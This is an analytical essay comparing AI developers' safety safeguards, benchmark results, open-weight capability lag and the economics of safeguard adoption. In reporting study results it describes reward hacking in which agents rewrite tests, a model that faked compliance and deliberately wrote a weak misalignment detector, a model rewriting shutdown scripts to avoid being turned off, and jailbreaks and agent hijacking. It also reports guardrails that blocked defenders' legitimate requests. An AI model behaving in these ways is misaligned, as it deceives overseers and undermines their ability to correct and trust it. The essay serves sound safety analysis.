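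A guard model also makes mistakes, and false alarms make up a larger share of its flags when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 90 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 23 flagged messages would be harmful. A small company with annoyed customers might then loosen the guard or turn it off, and neither decision would appear in a model card.

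The third option is to train on public safety data such as Aegis 2.0. This takes more skill than downloading a guard model, but the safety behavior is stored in the model's own weights and works without a second model. However, the training is limited by what the dataset covers, so a model trained mostly on English examples may learn little about harmful requests in Vietnamese. The model may also look safer than it is if testers draw questions from the same public sources.

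All three options are cheap enough that small companies have little excuse for having no safeguards at all, but they help much less with dangerous-capability evaluations. A start-up can't use a borrowed guard model to find out whether fine-tuning has made its own model better at something dangerous, and testing this properly requires experts most small companies can't afford. The danger is probably slight for a legal assistant, but it may not be for a model that a small company trains on virology papers.

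### What ordinary fine-tuning does to inherited safety training

Borrowed safety training is an unreliable solution because later fine-tuning can weaken it, even when the data isn't meant to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports this effect in models fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data. After training on one popular dataset, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers on the paper's test rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

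The test model is now very old. Newer safety training could be more durable, but later work gives little reason for confidence that it is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues looked at well-meaning users. They again treated the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as a routine problem, and noted that most developers who cause it are probably unaware of it.

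More surprisingly, seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup, and the randomness in the models' answers, noticeably changed the safety scores. A small developer might test its model once, get a good score and release it, but if it trained the model again on the same data, the new version could do much worse. One safety test after fine-tuning is clearly better than none, but running several would be safer.

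Fine-tuning can also damage more than refusals. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should rule over people. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned from the intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

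Unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers chose flawed code on purpose. But a company that trains a model on its own old software would include some security flaws by accident. Those flaws would be rarer and mixed with good code, so the effect should be weaker, though the experiment can't show by how much.

There are no good numbers on how often this happens in practice, but it is fairly clear that safety training a developer adopts by downloading a model can't be assumed to still work in the version the developer releases. The original laboratory's system card describes the model before it was changed, and small developers are the least likely to have the staff to repeat the safety tests.

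### Models published with their safeguards removed

Some people deliberately remove a model's safety training and publish the modified version. Their reasons vary. Novelists complain that models refuse to write violent scenes, security researchers want help with attack code, and some users object to a company deciding what they may ask. People with worse motives download the same files.

Sokhansanj, who also wrote the analysis of xAI's lawsuit, tried to count open-weight models with modified safety behaviour in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and identified 8,608 repositories. He tested 20 representative modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. On average, they complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

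A repository holds a model's files, and many of the 8,608 repositories contain the same modified model in a different format. More than half used a format suited to ordinary home computers. The number of distinct modified models is therefore smaller than 8,608. But the count can't include copies that people share privately, and it is more than a year old, so it can't be used to estimate how many modified versions of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro now exist.

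The top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so a hosting platform could in theory reduce the supply by acting against a few accounts. This would inconvenience casual users more than determined ones, since anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere.

The compliance figures don't measure how much harm the models could do. A small model may answer a question about making a weapon but get the chemistry wrong. But as open-weight models become more capable, the same modification exposes more useful knowledge.

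## Independent tests that put many developers on one scale

Safety scores in different companies' system cards are hard to compare because each company picks its own tests and conditions. Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Concordia AI run the same tests on models from many developers. They find very large gaps, which don't consistently match whether a model has open weights or which country its developer is from. Some of the widest gaps are between closed American models.

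### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks include manipulative design, ideological bias and answers that waste tokens, according to iAfrica, citing TechCrunch. The most striking published results concern reward hacking and indirect prompt injection.

A model reward-hacks when it exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, leaving its user with a success report for a program that still doesn't work. Indirect prompt injection is another name for agent hijacking, the planted-instruction attack that CAISI also tested.

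| Test | Model | Weights | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |
| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Closed | 2.3% |
| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Closed | 2.5% |
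| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 64.7% |
| Hijacked within 15 attacks | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Open | 94.3% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had higher rates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

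The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios, a small sample of the ways an agent can cheat. Gray Swan must have repeated the scenarios or graded them on a finer scale to get a rate of 0.8%, because one failure in 25 single attempts would give 4%. The gap of about three points between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could easily disappear with different scenarios, though the 50-point gap between Astra and Grok probably wouldn't. Astra's score also doesn't mean that OpenAI has solved the problem, since models the company was testing took part in the Hugging Face breach only a few months earlier.

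Reward hacking can also lead to worse behaviour than cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to write code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

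Anthropic found that cheating led to much less deception and sabotage when the model was told during training that cheating was allowed, while strict warnings against cheating led to more. Anthropic says it already uses this technique, but the technique doesn't explain Claude's low reward-hacking rate, because it limits the side effects of cheating rather than the cheating itself.

The hijacking rates need some interpretation too. Gray Swan counts a model as compromised if any of 15 attacks works, so the rate for a single attack is lower. Suppose that each attack has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 works is then

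1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

Setting this equal to the published rates gives a *p* of about 17% for Nemotron, 6.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon. Even at Argon's rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they fit the public competition that CAISI described, in which attackers hijacked all 13 leading models at least once.

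Google has models at both ends of the table. Argon and Carbon were the hardest to hijack, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated the most. Google may have put less work into the behaviour of Flash, which is a lighter model, or training that reduces one problem may do little for the other. A customer could not have predicted Flash's cheating from Google DeepMind's third place in the FLI Index.

A single score per developer would hide differences between types of failure. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a Risk Index that ranks models by their average on six tests for high-risk behaviours, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A model that fails 2% of the time on hijacking and 62% on reward hacking has the same average as one that fails 32% of the time on both, but a company that wants an agent to read its email should much prefer the first model.

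Gray Swan has some ties to AI developers. Anthropic reports results on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks, and Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Nvidia came last on hijacking, so favouritism seems unlikely, at least on that test. The partnership could matter more for future models, because a developer that helped write a test knows better than its competitors what to train for.

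### AISI's attempts to break safeguards

AISI measures how much work it takes to defeat a model's safeguards, which is often more informative than whether anyone can defeat them. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

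AISI compared the effort needed to defeat protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert defeated the first system's protections in about 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a newly developed attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

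AISI doesn't name the two systems, and the 40-fold difference between them may come from two companies' priorities as much as from six months of progress. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas, so the result doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. AISI itself warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that the progress isn't universal.

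AISI also made comparisons that isolate some of the causes:

- Two recent frontier models from different providers required very different amounts of expert time, even though the attackers sought the same kind of biological information from both.
- A single model took much longer to break on biological requests than on other malicious requests.
- Open-weight models fell very quickly compared with well-defended closed models, but took about as long as closed models from providers with weaker defences.

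The last comparison suggests that keeping weights closed makes strong protection possible but does not guarantee it. A closed developer can monitor conversations and fix weaknesses after release, but it has to pay for that work. AISI thinks differences between systems usually come from how much effort a company puts into its defences and which models it prioritises.

A model's general ability seems to matter little to how well it resists attacks. AISI and Gray Swan compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Low ability alone therefore doesn't explain a model's poor security, and developers can't count on their next models to be safer just because they are more capable.

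### Concordia AI's monitoring of 15 developers

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives models a capability score for what they could do and a safety score for how well they refuse, resist jailbreaks or behave honestly, depending on the area. Separate scores distinguish a weak model from a dangerous one, even when both get the same result on a refusal test. The platform also publishes a risk index.

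Concordia AI flags a model as being of most concern if no other model is both more capable and lower-scoring on safety. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 90 and 70. B is not flagged because A is more capable and less safe. A is flagged because it has the lowest safety score, and C because it is the most capable. In Concordia AI's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, most of the flagged models were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

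That report covered models from 15 developers. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. Cyber, biological and chemical risk peaked early and then declined in DeepSeek, Qwen and models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply in Grok, as did biological risk in Tencent's Hunyuan models.

Safeguards were generally poor. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, while 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty.

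Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models had similar capability and safety scores overall, but open-weight models did notably worse on biological safety. This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's hijacking results, which measure something different. Concordia AI averaged over many closed models, including poorly defended ones, and AISI had found that attackers get past the safeguards on those about as quickly as on open-weight models. The leading closed developers have also concentrated their filters on biology, so closed models should have their clearest advantage there.

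Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can buy or copy refusal data and filters, but have fewer ready-made remedies for an agent that deceives its user or resists correction. More customers and regulators also complain about harmful answers than ask how a model behaves when someone tries to shut it down.

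In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from a change in how it measures risk. The indices could also rise even if misuse safeguards improved, because capability can grow faster than protection.

### Holding country or openness fixed

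Averages by country also partly reflect whether the models are open-weight. Comparing pairs of models that share one characteristic is therefore more useful here, although each pair is only a single case.

| What the two models share | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US-owned developer | Hijacking | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open) 94.3%, Gemini 4 Argon (closed) 2.3% |
| Open weights | Hijacking | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (US) 94.3%, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) 64.7% |
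| US-owned developer and closed weights | Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 50.9%, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% |

Even between developers from the same country, the hijacking gap between the open-weight Nemotron and the closed-weight Argon is 92 percentage points. The two models differ in much more than openness, including their developers' priorities and probably their size. Still, UA.News reports that open models were generally more vulnerable to hijacking, and AISI's attack times also suggest this. The best-supported pattern in these results is that open-weight models are more vulnerable to attackers.

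Among open-weight models, the gap by country reverses, with the American model easier to hijack than the Chinese one. In CAISI's jailbreak tests, by contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss almost certainly complied far less often than DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than DeepSeek V4, although both are Chinese and open-weight. Nationality may still have some effect, but the individual developer seems to matter more.

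Grok and Astra don't differ in openness or nationality, so neither can explain the gap between them. Reward hacking doesn't involve an attacker, so a filter that catches malicious instructions may not help. Reward hacking probably depends more on how carefully a developer designs its training tasks and checks what its model learned from them. An open-weight developer could do this as well as a closed one.

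The published tracker results don't include a closed Chinese model, such as Qwen4-Max, so they can't show whether Chinese developers get the same benefit from keeping weights private. If Qwen4-Max resisted hijacking about as well as Gemini, that would be strong evidence that openness explains most of the apparent gap between the countries. If it did about as badly as Kimi, something other than openness would have to explain the gap.

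### DeepSeek with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tests the August version of V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, which isolates the effect of those guardrails. The results fill much of the gap that CAISI's and FAR.AI's separate tests left.

Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's answers lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. These ranges can't be subtracted from each other, because the largest fall and the largest gain may be for different types of risk. Even the smallest gain is substantial, and a company that runs the downloaded model without guardrails doesn't get that protection.

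The guardrails also affected the results of a loss-of-control test. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and in 12% with them. External protections may therefore help with more than misuse, although 12% is still a concerning rate.

Concordia AI found that the model was substantially safer than the April version, but clearly worse than the other tested models at refusing to persuade people on harmful topics. Its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself.

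With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. This comparison would favor DeepSeek if the other models, which included GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, had no guardrails. A hospital choosing a model to download would learn more from the results without guardrails, unless it planned to build similar guardrails itself.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says that it agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek did not help design the tests and could not revise or veto the findings. The unfavourable results make this easier to believe. A paid evaluator still has some reason to want repeat business, and a developer that expected a terrible report might not have commissioned one. The assessment is also a change for DeepSeek, whose own V4 report has no safety section.

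### What common tests miss

Models can take the same test under different conditions. As in CAISI's comparisons, closed models may have their developers' filters in place while downloaded ones have none. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter defends testing open models as released, because a company that hosts one itself will want to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in," according to iAfrica. The test is sensible for such a company, but it may underrate the same model's safety on a carefully run service.

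The length of a test also matters. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A benchmark that sends each request once would miss this and make two models look similar, even if one model's safeguards failed after a few more attempts and the other's lasted for hours.

Language is another source of error. A model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Vietnamese, and a filter may work in fewer languages than the model it protects. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 covered 50 languages, more than most outside evaluations do. Comparisons between countries are especially prone to this error because developers tend to train most carefully in the languages of their main customers. An English test could make a Chinese model look worse than it is for users in China, and American models tested in Chinese could have the same problem.

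The International AI Safety Report (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the new challenges for safety testing. Concordia AI saw it frequently in V4 Pro on some tests, including the one on resisting shutdown, and urges caution in interpreting those results. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, so the true rate of shutdown resistance could be above the measured 40%. The true rate could also be lower, because the model might treat the scenario as a game and act more dramatically than it would in real use.

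AISI reported that it had not yet caught a model deliberately underperforming on its own initiative, although some models could do so when told to. This is only moderately reassuring, because the report covers models released up to October 2025 and AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task.

Safety training can lower a model's capability scores by making it refuse test questions. A model that refuses a question testing its knowledge of dangerous biology loses the point and looks less capable, even though someone could remove the refusal from a downloaded copy. Concordia AI therefore checked its logs for refusals, and for signs that V4 Pro had seen the questions in training or found an unintended shortcut. It found few exact shortcuts, but it saw the model search directly for answers and exploit weaknesses in the test environment, which a tester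 who looked only at the final score could mistake for skill.

Finally, whoever chooses the tests influences which developers do well. OpenAI announced that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI found Claude more prone to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's own models. Claude also refused to answer up to 70% of the time on tests for made-up facts. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests related to terrorism and biological weapons with little resistance.

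Developers write tests for the problems they worry about and then train their models to avoid those problems, so a competitor's model starts at a disadvantage even if neither company cheats. Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have been unfair to OpenAI's models, particularly on tasks with external tools. Its most credible finding is probably that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, since that result favoured its competitor.

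## Whether adoption by a few firms counts as progress for the field

When a few companies adopt a strong safeguard and the rest don't, people who call this progress for the field could mean three things. They could mean that the field now knows how to build the safeguard, which is true if even one company has built it. They could mean that the safeguard covers most use of AI, which can be true if those few companies have most of the customers. Or they could mean that the safeguard prevents the harm, which depends largely on whether someone who wants to do harm can switch to a different model.

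### Three ways to add up individual efforts

Economists have a useful way to describe this. As Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained, they had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute to a public good, but other rules are possible. If the members contribute *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the community gets

- *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ if the good depends on the total,
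- min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) if it depends on the weakest contributor,
- max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) if it depends on the best one.

A chain follows the weakest-link rule. The search for a cure follows the best-shot rule, because one laboratory that succeeds is enough.

Knowledge of a safety technique can spread from a single company, since others can use the technique once it has been developed and published. Coverage grows as each company adopts the technique, in proportion to that company's share of use. Preventing misuse depends more on the least protected capable models, because someone who wants help with an attack needs only one that will give it.

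The rules also affect how much people contribute. Hirshleifer showed that communities underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. When one success is enough, everyone is tempted to wait for somebody else's, but anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the result for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

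That would be good news for AI misuse if all developers cared enough about preventing it. But a company that gains customers by releasing an open-weight model bears only a small part of any harm the model causes. Under a pure weakest-link rule, developers also have no reason to do more than the weakest contributor, so if one developer will never improve its safeguards, its competitors' extra effort is wasted. The leading companies use a similar argument when they make their pledges to pause conditional on what rivals do.

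### A worked example

Suppose there are nine firms. Three account for 70% of all use and block 90% of harmful requests. The other six account for the remaining 30% and block 20%.

Three of nine firms, or 33%, have strong safeguards. The use-weighted level is much higher:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The best level is 0.9 and the weakest is 0.2. A journalist could accurately report either number, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

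The use-weighted level equals the fraction of harmful requests blocked only if harmful users choose models the way everyone else does. Suppose instead that a fraction *m* of them switch to one of the weakest firms. The fraction blocked is then

0.69 × (1 − *m*) + 0.2 × *m*.

If half of them switch, the safeguards block about 45% of harmful requests, and if all of them do, only 20%.

The field's protection against misuse probably lies somewhere between the sum of all firms' efforts and the level of the weakest firm. Many people who misuse a chatbot act on impulse and won't look for another one, while a criminal group planning an attack probably will. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studied intermediate "weaker-link" goods, of which Hirshleifer's weakest-link good is an extreme case. This intermediate model seems to fit most misuse better than a simple sum or a pure weakest-link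 model.

The example also shows that an average can hide a lack of progress at the weakest firms. If the three leaders improve from 0.9 to 0.95, the use-weighted average rises by 0.035. It rises by the same amount if one of the six smaller firms, with 5% of use, improves from 0.2 to 0.9. Neither change raises the lowest level, which stays at 0.2 until all six smaller firms improve.

### Whose use to count

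The 70% in the example is invented, and real shares vary widely depending on what researchers count. One common source is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and counts the tokens they process. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens attributed to named models in one week. Among companies using OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

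However, OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. It processed about three trillion tokens a day, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Google's Gemini processed about 14 trillion a day through its developer interface in late 2025, OpenAI about 8.6 trillion in October 2025, and China as a whole about 140 trillion. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably use cheap open-weight models more than other users do.

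Downloads are another possible weight, but they leave out closed models. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* credits Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI with finding that Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8% in the year to August 2025. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a million customers while another never runs.

The table below keeps the safeguard levels from the example and changes only the weights.

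| Weight | Share of use with strong safeguards | Use-weighted level |
|---|---|---|
| The example's original shares | 70% | 0.69 |
| OpenRouter tokens, if only closed models have strong safeguards | 30.9% | 0.42 |
| Daily tokens at Google and OpenAI compared with all of China | 13.9% | 0.30 |
| Downloads, if the three leaders release no weights | 0% | 0.20 |

The use-weighted level in the example can be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.69 depending on the kind of use counted, so someone who says that strong safeguards cover "most use" has to specify which kind they mean. These figures are not estimates of how safe the field is. The third row combines figures from different dates, leaves out Anthropic, and gives all Chinese services a level of 0.2 even though the law in China requires public chatbots to have filters.

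Counting users would give yet another answer, probably one more favourable to companies with popular consumer chatbots, because a person who asks one question a week would count as much as a programmer whose agents run all day.

These weights don't measure attempts to cause harm, which can be a tiny part of traffic. In its cyber tests, AISI let a model use up to 100 million tokens for one simulated attack on a company's network. That is less than 0.001% of the tokens Gemini processed in a day. Safeguards could therefore cover 99.9% of use and still leave plenty of capacity for serious misuse.

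### The case for counting adoption by the leaders

Adoption by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matters more than adoption by three other developers would, because they make most of the leading models. A new dangerous ability will probably appear in one of their models first. If that model has strong safeguards, then for a while everyone who can use the new ability will be subject to them, even if dozens of weaker models have no safeguards.

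Other developers can also copy what the leaders publish. In early 2022, OpenAI described training a general-purpose assistant on human feedback, and Meta used a version of the method for Llama 2 about a year and a half later, in July 2023. Guard models took about as long to spread. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and Alibaba published its report on Qwen3Guard in 2025.

Frontier safety frameworks have spread much less evenly. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and five of the nine companies in the FLI Index had one by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. One likely reason is that a framework restricts a company's future choices, while a guard model mostly makes its product easier to sell.

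Data filtering shows why such dates can mislead. OpenAI built filters for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Meta was filtering its pretraining data by the time it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The gap looks like less than a year, but Meta may have started earlier without saying so, and the two companies' filters may have little in common.

These cases are too few, and too dependent on what companies disclose, to give a reliable average. They suggest that a useful, cheap technique takes one to two years to reach other major developers. They don't show that publication alone is enough to spread a technique, since commercial pressure would have pushed Meta to make Llama 2 helpful and inoffensive anyway.

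### How far behind are open-weight models?

A harmful user can avoid the leaders' safeguards by using a less protected model once one is capable enough. The protection the leaders provide therefore depends heavily on the capability lag, the time by which one group of models trails the most capable ones. Estimates of this lag for 2026 range from about two to eight months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. They compared models using a composite score based on many benchmarks, then averaged the daily gaps.

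Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better" in its rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the rule would probably treat Kimi as having caught up with Gemini. If the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

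CAISI's estimate of eight months is how far DeepSeek V4 trailed American models in April 2026, so it compares models that differ by country as well as openness. CAISI also used some tests that developers could not have seen. V4 scored 90% on a public set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 would be only about two months behind.

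Developers of open-weight models may train more heavily for public benchmarks, which would make their models score better on those benchmarks than on new tasks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance. Degraded hosting is less likely to explain CAISI's finding, because CAISI ran V4 itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up.

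Epoch AI and CAISI seem to have a similar view of how good the models are, and much of the difference between their headline numbers comes from how they convert the capability gap into months. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Just after GPT-5.5 came out, CAISI found V4 about as capable as GPT-5.

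For misuse, the lag on dangerous skills matters more than the lag on general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the lag in cyber skills in the summer of 2026, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

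Later results don't show that the cyber gap is still closing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This estimate can't be compared directly with AISI's range because the tests were different. But AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump closed models made in April 2026.

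The most recent estimate of the lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. An estimate made on a release day will therefore usually be shorter than an average over several months.

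| Source | Models compared | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | General, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and leading closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and leading closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
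| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | General | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

A model with a short general lag can also be much further behind in a particular skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. But AISI and CAISI jointly found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, though it outperformed GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

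These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes keep their best models private, so the true lag behind the most capable systems is probably longer. But private models don't matter much for misuse by the public, because nobody outside the company can use them.

A similar but rough comparison is possible for safety. According to Raschka, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days, or about four months, behind on capability when it came out in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without its filter gave slightly more unsafe answers than a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it was at least eight months behind an OpenAI model on safety. With the filter on, it did about as well as OpenAI's much newer o1. This is only one test, and OpenAI's own filters may have improved GPT-4o's score. Still, safety-lag estimates for current models would be useful too.

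### What the lag buys against misuse

Suppose 100 people a month want help with a new kind of attack, and all of them choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to help. At first only closed models are capable enough, and their safeguards stop 90% of these people, so 10 a month get help. After six months an open-weight model catches up. Its safeguards stop only 20%, so 80 people a month get help.

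Over two years, 1,500 people get help (6 months × 10 + 18 months × 80). If every model had weak safeguards from the start, 1,920 people would get help, so the leaders' safeguards prevent 420 cases. Strong safeguards on every capable model would prevent 1,680, so the leaders achieve a quarter of what universal adoption would. That share shrinks over time because the leaders' safeguards prevent cases only in the first six months.

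Not all real attackers will switch, for the reasons already given, so this calculation understates how much the leaders' safeguards reduce casual misuse. It is probably close to right for a determined and reasonably skilled attacker, who may even prefer an open-weight model because nobody can monitor or ban its users. An open-weight model can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

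AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders can use the most capable closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A few months help more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, while a government needs much longer to prepare its hospitals for a new pathogen.

Even in software, a fix helps only after people install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Defenders who take months to update their systems may lose most of the time that the leading developers' safeguards gave them.

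The lag could still have lasting value if defenders always have better models than attackers. Attackers would eventually get each ability, but by then defenders would have used it for several months and moved on to something stronger. This works only if the leading companies give defenders access. According to @IT, Hugging Face asked closed models for help after its July breach, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead. Strong safeguards at the leading companies can therefore slow down defenders too, and defenders sometimes benefit from weaker safeguards elsewhere.

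Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. He seems right about organisations with few technical staff, which are also the least likely to run their own model for defence.

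Open-weight developers can lengthen the lag by waiting before they release a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. According to @IT, the analyst firm RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, though companies' reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews to commercial interests. A commercial delay is just as useful to defenders while it lasts.

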